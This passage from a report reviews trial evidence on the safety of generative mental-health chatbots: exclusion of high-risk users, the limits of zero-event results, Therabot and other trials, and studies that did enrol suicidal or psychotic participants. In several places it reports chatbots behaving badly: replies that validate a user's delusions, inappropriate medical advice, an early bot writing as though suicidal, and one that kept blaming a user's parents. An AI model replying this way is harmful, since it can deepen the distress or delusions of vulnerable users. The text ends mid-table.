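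The equivalent assumption for chatbots, that excluded users are at least as likely to come to harm as eligible ones, is reasonable but much less useful. It only raises the lower end of the range from 0.0095% to 0.01%, and it doesn't change the upper end, which is the one that matters for safety. Only an assumption that limits excluded users' risk can lower the upper end.

| Assumed risk among excluded users | Overall risk if they are 5% of users | Overall risk if they are 15% of users |
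|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 0.01% to 5.01% | 0.01% to 15.01% |
| At least as high as among eligible users | 0.01% to 5.01% | 0.01% to 15.01% |
| At most 10% | 0.01% to 0.51% | 0.01% to 1.51% |
| Between 1% and 4% | 0.06% to 0.21% | 0.16% to 0.61% |
| The same as among eligible users | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A ceiling such as 10% might come from health records of how often similar patients attempt suicide. It would be too low if those patients were getting treatment that chatbot users lack, or if people turned to the chatbot mainly during their worst weeks. The patients in those records also weren't using it, so the records can't rule out that the chatbot raises the risk.

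Extrapolation could give a narrower range, such as 1% to 4%. A trial with a looser cutoff would include people who think about death or self-harm on several days, and researchers could extend the trend from them to people who have such thoughts nearly every day. This works only if risk rises smoothly, and it may instead jump when a person forms a plan. For psychosis there may be no trend to extend, because a trial that bars everyone with delusions has no data on people with only a few.

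Zivich and colleagues suggest drawing on outside knowledge, including observational studies, trials of similar treatments and panels of experts. In their test, accurate outside information about women made the estimate almost exactly right, while inaccurate information led to an overestimate of the benefit. When they allowed for a wide range of possible differences between men and women, the result was less precise but still favoured the kit. Allowing for a wide range suits the chatbot case, where knowledge about excluded users is poor. It requires developers to report a range and state where it came from.

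Every row of the table also depends on knowing the excluded share. If a developer knows only that the share is between 5% and 15%, the last column gives the correct upper figure.

### What zero events can show

The example so far assumes that the trial measures the risk of eligible people exactly. Real chatbot trials are small, and often nobody in them has the harm in question. This does little to rule out a risk to eligible people. If no events occur among *n* people, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

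If each of *n* people has a risk *r* of the event, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, which is where the 3 comes from. At any higher risk, the chance of a trial with no events is below 5%.

If a trial group of 106 people has no suicide attempts, the true rate could still be about 2.8% (3/106), or one attempt for every 35 people. Even if all 106 had the 2% risk of the excluded group, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no harm. To show that the risk is no higher than 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 people without a single event.

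The 2.8% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make unobserved harms look more frequent than they are. It also notes that the rule works for subgroups, which is where exclusion matters most. If five of the 106 people were high-risk and none of the five came to harm, the upper limit on the risk for high-risk people is 45%, using the exact calculation that small numbers require. If none were high-risk, the trial sets no limit below 100% for that group. If 5% of users are excluded, the result from the arm of 106 allows an overall risk of up to about 7.7%, compared with 5.01% when the risk of eligible people was known exactly.

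The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. Researchers who never ask about suicidal thoughts after enrolment can report none, however many participants they enrol. A four-week trial provides little evidence about a dependence or a delusion that takes months to develop.

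### When the effect changes direction

Excluded users are ill, and some would have come to harm without the chatbot, so a high rate of harm among them does not show that the chatbot caused it. To judge the chatbot, one needs to know its effect, which is the difference between their risk of harm with it and their risk without it.

The size or direction of an effect can also depend on a characteristic of the person, which statisticians call effect modification. Replies that only benefit an eligible user could therefore make an excluded user worse. A warm reply telling a user that their fear makes sense and that they are right to trust their feelings may comfort someone who is anxious about a job interview, but someone who has become convinced that the neighbours are poisoning the water may take it as confirmation. Encouragement to begin an ambitious project might get a depressed person out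 of bed, but a person in a manic episode might spend their savings on the project.

The example also needs the share of people who would have come to harm without the chatbot. Suppose that share is 0.02% for eligible people, so the chatbot halves their risk. Nobody knows the share for excluded people, and it could be lower or higher than the 2% seen with the chatbot.

| | Eligible users | Excluded users | All users, with 5% excluded |
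|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with the chatbot | 0.01% | 2% | 0.11% |
| Risk without it, if it harms excluded users | 0.02% | 1% | 0.07% |
| Risk without it, if it helps excluded users | 0.02% | 3% | 0.17% |

The chatbot halves the risk of serious harm among trial participants, whatever its effect on excluded users. If excluded users would have had a 1% risk without the chatbot, releasing it to a million people prevents 95 cases among eligible users and causes 500 among excluded users. If they would have had a 3% risk, releasing it prevents 595 cases, most of them among excluded users. Counting harm among users after release measures only their risk with the chatbot, not their risk without it. Because distress can drive people both to self-harm and to a chatbot, a high count is consistent with either scenario.

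Worst-case bounds do not show whether the chatbot increases or reduces harm overall. In principle, it could prevent harm to every excluded user or cause harm to every one, so if they make up 5% of users, the overall effect could be anywhere from roughly −5 to +5 percentage points. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, study a related problem, in which some people could never have received one of the treatments being compared. They show that bounds of this kind can settle the direction of the effect only if the missing group is small relative to the effect measured in everyone else. This condition is very unlikely to be met when the harm is rare. In the example, the effect among eligible people is 0.01 percentage points, which is tiny relative to a missing group of 5%.

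Knowing how often excluded people come to harm without the chatbot can put a much tighter limit on its possible benefit than on its possible harm. If records show that about 3% would come to harm without it, the chatbot can prevent harm to at most that 3%, which limits the overall benefit to 0.15 percentage points plus its effect on eligible people. But it could harm up to 97% of excluded people, because that many would otherwise have been unharmed.

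### Antidepressants and the benefit that trials may miss

The dispute over antidepressants for young people shows how hard it is to tell whether a drug raises or lowers suicide risk when trials have left out the patients at highest risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 trials in children and adolescents. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, about 4% of participants on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and nobody died by suicide. The FDA put its most prominent warning on the drugs, but most of the trials had excluded young people at high risk of suicide.

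The Institute of Medicine's *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010), a workshop summary, records objections to these exclusions. The statistician Joel Greenhouse compared adolescents in the trials with those in a national survey and found significantly more suicidality in the survey. Weisberg and colleagues used statistical models to show that stricter entry criteria can inflate the apparent relative risk. This could happen if the drugs make a few mildly ill patients worse and help severely ill ones, because trials that exclude the severely ill would record the harm and miss much of the benefit. They concluded that narrow criteria, chosen out of caution, might in the long run hurt the people the research was meant to help.

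Thomas Laughren of the FDA was not persuaded. He cited a study that compared patients who had attempted suicide with similar patients who had not. It also linked antidepressants to suicidality in young people and found no link in adults. He added that the warning only alerts doctors to a possible risk. The study gives his argument some support because it did not rely on trial participants. But doctors tend to prescribe drugs to sicker patients, which weakens studies of this type. Another large one, which Robert Valuck presented at the workshop, found after adjustment that antidepressants protected against suicide attempts.

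The missing evidence could therefore count for a treatment as well as against it. The lack of trial data on high-risk users does not prove that chatbots are dangerous for them, and a regulator who barred these users because of it might deprive some of them of help. *Decreased suicide rates in recent antidepressant clinical trials* warns that as researchers get better at screening out suicidal patients, they may lose the chance to learn how drug treatment affects them. It adds that researchers could instead use the same screening tools to recruit high-risk patients, as Khan and colleagues did when they tested the antidepressant citalopram together with lithium in acutely suicidal people.

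## What randomised chatbot trials report about harm

In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, in *NEJM AI*. It is one of the few chatbot trials in which staff read the conversations, so it gives an unusually direct record of what can go wrong.

### The Therabot trial

The team recruited 210 adults across the United States through online advertisements and sorted them into three groups: major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes the participants as diagnosed with these conditions, but according to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, they qualified through questionnaire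 scores.

Investigators randomly assigned 106 people to get Therabot immediately and 104 to an eight-week waiting list. The app prompted the first group daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the investigators' own research centre, reports that 95% of them used it. These users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

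Dartmouth's headline results for its Therabot chatbot are a 51% fall in depressive symptoms, a 31% fall in anxiety and a 19% fall in concerns about weight and body image. These figures compare users with their own starting scores, and people often improve while they wait for treatment, so the difference between the groups is a better guide. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that depression scores on the PHQ-9, which run from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list. The waiting-list group therefore improved about 43% as much as the Therabot group. The 3.5-point difference is a substantial benefit, though participants rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app.

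Staff in the Therabot trial had to step in 28 times, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health: 15 times for safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal ideation, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The safety concerns involved at most 14% of the Therabot group, since some people may have raised concern more than once. In the body dysmorphic disorder trial, 11 of 80 participants (also 14%) set off alerts. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but such a rate may depend more on who takes part in these trials than on the software.

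The 15 safety concerns cannot be compared with the control group, because people on the waiting list had no conversations for staff to read. If some of them became suicidal, nobody would have noticed in the same way. The count therefore cannot show whether Therabot made suicidal thoughts more or less common. The 13 corrections are easier to interpret, because an inappropriate reply is the chatbot's error. But staff corrected those replies, so nobody knows how many would have led to harm.

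### Why suicidal thoughts appeared despite screening

The registration excludes people "currently being treated for active suicidality (measured with C-SSRS)", bipolar disorder or active psychosis. The wording is ambiguous because it literally bars only people in treatment for suicidality, whereas the C-SSRS measures suicidal thoughts and behaviour whether or not someone is being treated. The registration also gives no cutoff. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe the rule as an exclusion for suicidal ideation and also list severe depression, which the registration doesn't mention. Someone with untreated suicidal thoughts could therefore have been eligible under the registration's literal wording but not under Olisaeloka and colleagues' description.

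Even a strict exclusion rule would not have kept suicidal thoughts out of the trial. Screening happens once, and participants then had access to the chatbot for eight weeks, long enough for depression to worsen. A rule that excludes only active suicidality also admits people with passive thoughts of death, and some applicants hide what would disqualify them.

Some alerts were probably false alarms. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the software sometimes flags people who talk about death but don't intend to act on it. The 15 interventions may therefore have involved people who got worse, people the screen missed and people who were never in danger.

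Developers who restrict a chatbot to low-risk users still need to prepare it for suicidal ones, because people can report suicidal thoughts after they pass screening. These reports don't make the trial a test in high-risk users, though. A person who mentions suicidal thoughts in the fifth week of a depression trial may be much less ill than someone who would have been excluded at the start because of their C-SSRS answers, and there is no reason to expect such cases to provide any information about psychosis or mania.

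### What staff supervision changes

Therabot's developers spent two of their first five years on safety, including a separate model that looks for signs of crisis in users' messages. According to Hepburn, when the model found one, a button with direct links to emergency services and crisis lines began to flash, and a member of the care team called or texted the user to assess the danger. Therabot continued the conversation even if the user ignored the calls. Clinicians and researchers also reviewed the chatbot's replies and contacted participants to correct bad ones.

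Earlier failures gave the team reason to watch closely. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that Dartmouth's first attempt at a therapy chatbot wrote as though it were suicidal, and that a second kept blaming the user's problems on her parents.

The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a clinical team. If a company released the same software without the team, the average benefit might be largely the same, because the 28 interventions involved at most 28 of the 106 participants. The safety results are much less likely to be the same, because they describe what happened to people in danger after a human had contacted them.

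Few companies could afford to copy the arrangement. The participants sent roughly 26,000 messages. At the trial's rates, a million people using Therabot for eight weeks would send about 250 million messages, which would require about 140,000 safety interventions and 120,000 corrections. Many of these would be needed at times such as the middle of the night, when Dartmouth noticed that use rose.

Olisaeloka and colleagues also doubt that anyone can review every reply outside a trial. They suggest software that flags risky conversations for people to check. This is more practical, but staff who see only the flagged conversations won't find out what the software missed, so someone still has to read a sample of the others.

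When the trial came out, Heinz said that no generative system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning that such systems can become dangerous to users in crisis if clinicians don't oversee them. As of July 2026, Therabot was in beta testing, and further trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to bring Therabot to the public with clinical monitoring, so they now have a commercial interest in the results of those trials.

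### Other chatbot trials

A trial of Woebot had a better design for detecting harm. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes how researchers gave 81 people a version with generative elements and 79 people the ordinary rule-based version, without participants or researchers knowing who had which. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so staff could look for harm in the same way in both, and any excess in the first group would point to the generative elements.

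Its exclusion rule was also fairly loose, barring people with a suicidal plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year, but not everyone with suicidal thoughts. Before the trial, the developers had tested the system with up to 42 invented user personas. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the trial recorded no serious harms but four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking.

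However, the trial lasted only two weeks, had no follow-up, and tested a heavily filtered system that never reached the general public. Woebot's developer closed the app in 2025, as *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* recounts.

The trial of the chatbot Wysa shows how much findings about harm depend on what researchers count as harm. Wysa draws on a predetermined library of content, so the trial is not evidence about generative replies. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, offered it to patients waiting for talking therapy in London. They screened 2,161 patients and randomised 76. They excluded patients with suicidal ideation, recent psychosis or a score above 15 on a depression or anxiety questionnaire. They considered dropping the score limits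 to recruit more people, but worried about the added risk.

Four users nevertheless triggered the app's escalation function, and the software flagged suicidal language from one user. The researchers directed these users to help. They reported identifying no adverse events, but they relied on patients' health records to find them, and those records would show only what patients told the service or a crisis team. The Therabot team might also have reported none if it had looked only at health records.

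| | Therabot | Generative Woebot | Wysa (not generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 210 | 160 | 76, of whom 46 completed follow-up |
| Compared with | Waiting list | Rule-based Woebot | Waiting list, with usual care |
| Main exclusions for risk | Active suicidality, bipolar disorder, active psychosis | Suicidal plan or intent, attempt in past 12 months | Suicidal ideation, psychosis within 6 months, severe symptoms |
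| Length | 4 weeks with prompts, 4 without | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Supervision | Staff reviewed replies and contacted users at risk | Automatic filters; staff logged possible adverse events | Staff reviewed alerts and phoned at 3 weeks |
| Safety findings | 15 safety interventions, 13 corrected replies | 4 instances of undesired behaviour, no serious harms | 4 escalations, 1 flag for suicidal language, no adverse events in records |

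The last row is not a sound basis for ranking the three products. Therabot has the most recorded problems partly because its staff looked hardest for them. In the Wysa trial, 12 of the 30 app users who completed follow-up never opened a conversation, so there was little to find.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study without a control group, tested an early generative chatbot. The software issued automatic safety alerts for 8% of participants. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required them to contact the person. The prompt review is reassuring, but the 8% depends on how sensitive the software was and leaves out anyone whose distress it missed.

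Most people who use a chatbot for support don't use any of these products. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary use because it tested ChatGPT. The researchers assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. They concluded that the trends they saw might need a larger sample and longer treatment to become clinically meaningful. If the groups were equal, each had about 60 people, which is too few to compare the two chatbots on any uncommon harm.

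### How studies record harm

Of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, only two, of Therabot and Woebot, reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events. None of the 21 defined what an adverse event would be for a generative chatbot. Without a definition, two teams could review the same conversations and report different totals, for example if they disagreed about whether to count a false statement about medication that the user ignored.

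Most of the studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Among the exceptions, Britain's National Health Service used Limbic Care alongside group therapy, with clinicians supervising, and two other chatbots, Clare and Emohaa, had moderators who reviewed flagged content. Five of the 21 studies excluded people for suicidal ideation, a far smaller share than in the wider field of digital treatments. Many of the studies were early tests of prototypes, and some may not have asked about suicide at all, so the smaller share is not a sign of greater openness to high-risk users.

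The products also handle a crisis in opposite ways. Clare refers the user to crisis services and blocks further use of the app, whereas Therabot continues the conversation. Jacobson argued to Hepburn that cutting off a suicidal person could do serious harm, and that it is better for them to keep something they are willing to use. The opposing argument is that each further reply from a language model could be dangerous. Both arguments are plausible, and none of the trials described here compared the two approaches. Several other studies only told users to seek help elsewhere in an emergency.

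Poor safety reporting predates generative chatbots. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023) reviewed 23 studies of apps, websites and virtual-reality treatments. Eight of them (35%) collected no safety data, even though the review selected studies that addressed safety in some way. The most common precaution was to exclude high-risk groups.

Some studies reported no adverse events even though they had found harm. One tested an online insomnia treatment in 3,755 students and reported none, although the treatment led to a sustained increase in mania. The researchers had recorded adverse events only when participants mentioned them unprompted. People in the early stages of mania often feel unusually well and may see nothing to report, so this method is particularly likely to miss harm in one of the groups this report covers.

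A treatment with more reported adverse events is not always worse. In a trial of online therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, 15 of 47 participants in the treatment group had adverse events, compared with 6 of 47 in the comparison group. Most were temporary rises in anxiety or low mood. Therapy that asks people to face their fears is likely to cause some distress, and recording it in both groups lets readers judge whether the benefit is worth the distress.

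*Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) found similar gaps in another set of 23 trials. Sixteen mentioned adverse events, but only six reported any in their main results paper. Two declared adverse events "not applicable". Some trials that reported no adverse events listed reasons for dropping out that were, or could have been, adverse events.

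Statements about adverse events were more common in trials where people helped to deliver the treatment (9 of 11) than in trials with only remote support or none (6 of 12). Chatbot trials may therefore be less likely to include such statements, since the main attraction of chatbots is that they work without staff.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

Articles about chatbots often state that only 16% of those built on language models have undergone clinical testing. For example, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) credits the figure to a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues, but describes it in two ways. The introduction says that 16% of chatbot "interventions" have undergone rigorous efficacy testing. Later, the paper gives 16% as the proportion of studies of language-model chatbots that tested clinical efficacy, compared with 50% for rule-based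 chatbots.

The second description is more precise. If ten studies examine the same chatbot and only one tests whether it relieves depression, then only 10% of the studies tested efficacy, even though the chatbot has been tested. The figure therefore does not show that 84% of products are untested. It also does not show that the other studies were bad, since a young field produces many studies of whether people can and will use a product.

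It also doesn't measure safety, since a study can test efficacy thoroughly and collect no data on harm. On safety, Suhas and colleagues cite more useful figures from a different 2025 review, by Gaus and colleagues. Of the studies of language-model tools meant for patients or clients, 18% had a protocol for detecting acute risk such as self-harm, and 16% screened the model's output for potentially harmful replies.

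### Which harms these trials could have detected

The trials provide reasonable evidence that generative chatbots can relieve symptoms, on average, over a few weeks in adults who passed screening. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations in the chatbots' favour. The confidence interval, from 0.004 to 0.59, only just excludes zero.

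The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.85 to 1.67, so in some settings a chatbot could leave people considerably worse off on average. The range is wide partly because the trials have little in common. One involved students on an English course and another patients who were about to consent to knee surgery. The search for studies ended in early March 2025, three weeks before the Therabot results came out.

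An average can also hide people who get worse. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* cites a deterioration rate of about 12% in digital treatments, similar to the rate in face-to-face therapy. If 12% of a control group deteriorated, a trial the size of Therabot's would, by the standard formula, have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the chatbot raised the rate to about 27%. It could easily miss a smaller rise, even if one more user in ten got worse.

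Detecting rarer harms requires far larger trials. If 0.5% of people in a control group attempted suicide, researchers would need about 4,700 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. There was no serious harm among the 81 users of generative Woebot, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be nearly 4%.

None of the three trials in the table followed people for longer than 12 weeks, which is too short to detect harms that take many months to develop. It isn't clear that the benefits last that long either. Suhas and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 18 trials in which improvement peaked at about eight weeks and had largely disappeared at a three-month follow-up.

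The trials offer almost no direct evidence about people with psychosis, mania or serious suicidal intent, and some of the newer trials won't provide it either. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Therapy and Tech Study* describes a planned trial in which 204 people who already see a therapist either add a chatbot such as ChatGPT or carry on as before. It excludes anyone who has ever been diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, or hospitalised for suicidality.

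## Studies that enrolled suicidal or psychotic participants

Some researchers run trials with the people whom chatbot trials exclude. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* (Bryan, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that enrolled 339 patients on six US psychiatric wards between April 2022 and April 2024. All were in hospital because they had attempted suicide or were thinking of it with intent to harm themselves. The researchers calculated how many people to recruit by assuming that about 52 participants would attempt suicide during the study, and an ethics board approved the trial.

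Researchers can therefore study at least some high-risk people ethically. But most such studies have excluded some of the people at greatest risk, and most have tested structured programmes rather than open-ended conversation.

### A suicide-prevention app for hospital patients

The app in the hospital trial teaches CBT for suicide prevention in 12 modules of 10 to 15 minutes, partly through a chatbot. The comparison group got a similar-looking app that covered safety planning and general information but taught no skills for managing emotions or rethinking negative thoughts. Both groups also had usual care, including a risk assessment, a safety plan and referral to outpatient treatment. A researcher helped each participant install the app on the ward. After discharge, participants used it as much as they wanted, and the therapy group completed an average of 4.4 sessions.

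The team planned to compare the groups after 31, 39 and 47 suicide attempts, and to stop early if the app was clearly preventing attempts or if a longer trial had little chance of showing a benefit (futility). The results crossed the futility boundary at the first comparison, and an independent safety board recommended that the team stop enrolling.

Among people with follow-up data, 20 of 127 in the therapy group had attempted suicide, compared with 11 of 139 in the comparison group. Bryan and colleagues report no difference in the time to a first attempt, because the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). But their best estimate is that people in the therapy group attempted suicide at twice the rate of the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval, 0.96 to 4.19 times, ranges from a very small benefit to a fourfold increase.

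There are reasons not to conclude that the app caused harm. More people in the therapy group had borderline personality disorder (26% against 15%), which often involves self-harm, although adjusting for this and two other risk factors only lowered the ratio to 1.94. When the team also counted attempts that the person or someone else had broken off, the therapy group had fewer in total (34 against 49). The published figures are also inconsistent, since the paper reports that 20 people in the therapy group made at least one actual attempt, but its table lists only 17 such attempts for that group.

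An unplanned analysis of participants with earlier attempts found 58% fewer attempts per person-year in the therapy group. The app therefore looks dangerous when counting people who attempted suicide but helpful when counting attempts, perhaps because a few people who attempt repeatedly can account for most of the attempts. The trial's main measure was the time to a person's first attempt. Researchers choose the main measure in advance so that they can't later pick whichever result looks better.

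After 24 weeks, suicidal thoughts, scored on a 38-point scale, had fallen by 17.4 points in the therapy group and 14.7 in the comparison group, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.053). Bryan and colleagues still conclude that the app led to a sustained reduction, because the groups' scores followed significantly different patterns over time. If they had measured only suicidal thoughts, the app would have looked mildly promising, so researchers who want to show that a chatbot is safe for suicidal people also need to count attempts.

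### Online trials for suicidal thoughts

Trials that recruit from the public have no ward staff to rely on. In *Reducing Suicidal Ideation*, van Spijker, Majo and colleagues (2012) tested a six-week self-help website in the Netherlands. The website was for people with suicidal thoughts, but the researchers turned away 562 of the 1,268 people who completed the screening (44%) because their suicidal thoughts or depression were too severe. An automatic message referred them to other services.

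Another 417 people qualified but never returned the consent form, which required them to identify themselves and their family doctor. The team suspects that the loss of anonymity put them off. The remaining 236 people took part. Within six weeks, 35% of those with access to the website had improved by a clinically significant amount, compared with 21% of those on a waiting list.

Staff phoned 50 participants whose scores rose above the cutoffs and contacted the family doctors of 12 of them. They did not withdraw anyone after a call, whereas the Wellness Together Canada trial planned for such withdrawals. Eleven people reported a suicide attempt, four in the website group and seven on the waiting list, and nobody died by suicide. The Dutch suicide-prevention platform 113Online then offered the programme to the public, probably including people the trial would have rejected.

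*Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* tested an English version in Australia with no limit on severity. Participants could stay anonymous because the researchers and a crisis line identified them by a code, which each person had to get by contacting the line before enrolling. Only 446 of the 995 people who consented did so, which means this step also kept many people out. More than half of the 418 who enrolled had attempted suicide at some point.

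Participants who scored high on questions about suicidal thoughts received a prompt to contact the crisis line. The line tried to reach those who had left contact details but did not get in touch within two days. Over the year, it phoned 59 people in the therapy group and 37 in the comparison group, which took a course on healthy living. The difference was significant, but the therapy group had started with more intense suicidal thoughts, so the programme may not have caused it.

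Suicidal thoughts became less severe in both groups, with no overall difference between them. Twelve people in the therapy group and 11 in the comparison group reported a suicide attempt. These numbers may be too low, because two thirds of participants did not complete the 12-month questionnaire, and those who dropped out had been more depressed at the start and had reported more suicidal behaviour. Because the trial was anonymous, the researchers also could not tell whether any of the participants who stopped responding had died by suicide.

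The Australian trial of the Dutch programme allowed severely ill people to enrol and replaced the waiting list with a more demanding comparison. Either change may explain why the programme no longer appeared to work, but the two trials can't separate their effects.

*The effect of a therapeutic smartphone application on suicidal ideation* (Torok, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a better result for LifeBuoy, an app that teaches people to tolerate distress and manage their emotions. The trial enrolled 455 Australians aged 18 to 25 who had thought about suicide in the past year, 44% of whom had attempted it at some point. LifeBuoy reduced suicidal thoughts more than a sham app did, by d = 0.45 after six weeks and 0.34 three months later.

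In the follow-up surveys, two people using LifeBuoy and up to seven using the sham app reported a recent suicide attempt. None of the attempts required medical care. But the surveys, on days 43 and 132, each covered only the previous 30 days, so they missed any attempts during the other 72 days, more than half of the study. Many participants also did not answer.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Suicide prevention using self-guided digital interventions* (Torok, Han and colleagues, 2020), pooled 16 comparisons with 4,398 participants. On average, apps and websites reduced suicidal thoughts slightly (g = 0.18). The effect was 0.23 for programmes aimed at suicidal thoughts and 0.12, which was not statistically significant, for those aimed at depression. This is a reason not to assume that a chatbot designed for depression will also help its suicidal users.

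### Whom the researchers still excluded

The trial of a smartphone therapy for body dysmorphic disorder had stricter limits on recent suicidal thoughts than these trials, but it admitted people with past attempts. At some point during treatment, 20 of its 80 participants reported worse thoughts about death or suicide than in the week before the trial. Jaroszewski and colleagues found that only one person's thoughts became worse than at any earlier time in their life. Clinicians judged everyone they reached after an alert to be at low risk of attempting suicide soon.

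| Trial | People enrolled | Main exclusions for risk | People who reported an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body dysmorphic disorder app | 80 | Active suicidal thoughts in past month; bipolar or psychotic disorder ever | 0 |
| Hospital app | 339 | Psychosis or mania that prevented informed consent | 31 |
| Dutch website | 236 | Severe suicidal thoughts or severe depression | 11 |
| Australian website | 418 | Attempt in past month; psychotic disorder ever | 23 |
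| LifeBuoy | 455 | Attempt in past month; psychosis or bipolar disorder ever | Up to 9 |

More than 70 participants in these five trials attempted suicide, and one person, in the comparison group of the hospital trial, is known to have died by suicide. These numbers don't allow a fair comparison of the products, because the trials lasted from six weeks to two years and measured attempts differently, and the zero in the first row comes from the smallest trial.

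Only the hospital trial deliberately recruited people straight after a suicide attempt. The two Australian trials excluded such people, although they are at high risk of another attempt. Torok and colleagues acknowledge that including people with recent suicidal behaviour would have made it easier to detect harm from LifeBuoy.

The hospital trial also had the least restrictive rule on psychosis and mania. People with a diagnosis could enroll if they could understand what they were agreeing to, and 65 participants (19%) had bipolar disorder. LifeBuoy's researchers excluded anyone with a lifetime diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Testing whether people can currently consent protects them at least as well as excluding them by diagnosis, and it excludes fewer people. However, a trained person has to make the judgement, which is easier on a ward than through an online form.

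### Trials in people with schizophrenia

Digital treatments for psychosis have also reached large trials. Motivista, previously called CT-155, is a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation, little pleasure and social withdrawal. The FDA cleared it for sale in the United States on 30 July 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026), and the company announced the clearance in October. The 510(k) route requires a product to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA's database lists Motivista under behavioural therapy devices for depression.

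The main 16-week trial randomised 457 people with schizophrenia (Psychiatric News, *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia*, 2026). Negative symptom scores improved by 6.8 points with the app and 4.2 with a comparison app (d = 0.36) (Kuntz, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, 2026). There were no serious adverse events related to the treatment, which is reassuring, but this leaves out any serious events that the investigators judged unrelated.

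These results don't show that the app is safe for someone in a psychotic episode. The trial's protocol, *Effectiveness, Engagement, and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, required at least 12 weeks on stable antipsychotic medication. The FDA's clearance similarly covers only adults whose hallucinations and delusions are stable and who use the app alongside care from a clinician. The chatbot users of most concern include people whose delusions are new or growing and who may have no clinician.

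AVATAR therapy works directly with hallucinations. A person who hears a distressing voice helps design a digital face for it, then practises standing up to it while a therapist speaks through the face. The therapist controls what the avatar says and can stop at any moment. Good results would therefore provide little evidence about the safety of a language model that generates replies without a therapist supervising.

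InterSePT, a drug trial published in 2003, enrolled people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder who were at high risk of suicide. It compared clozapine with another established antipsychotic, so no participant had to go without treatment. Chatbot developers have no established chatbot treatment for psychosis to use as a comparison, but they could give every participant ordinary psychiatric care.

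### Sona, a generative chatbot with clinicians on call

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) studied Sona, a generative chatbot for psychological well-being that is much closer to the chatbots people use on their own. The study recruited US adults through two online research panels and did not exclude people with suicidal thoughts. In phase 1 (April 2026), 624 people completed the first questionnaire, and in phase 2 (July), another 650 did. Phase 2 participants had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so that enough people would mention suicide to test the system.

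The safety procedure had these steps:

1. The participant fills in the PHQ-9 in the app. This is a fixed questionnaire that the chatbot neither words nor scores. Any answer above zero on item 9, about thoughts of death or self-harm, brings up a message with crisis lines and alerts the clinical team.
2. In phase 2, a separate language model also reads each conversation after it ends and alerts the team if it finds evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others.
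3. A clinician phones the participant. If nobody answers, the clinician emails a list of resources, and the team tries up to three more times over the next three days. In phase 2, clinicians could also send text messages.
4. The clinician asks four screening questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If any answer is yes, a fifth question asks whether the person is having thoughts of killing themselves right now.
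5. People who answer yes to any of the first four questions are offered a fuller assessment and, if needed, a safety plan. If the answer to the fifth is also yes, the team can involve the person's emergency contact or local crisis services.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
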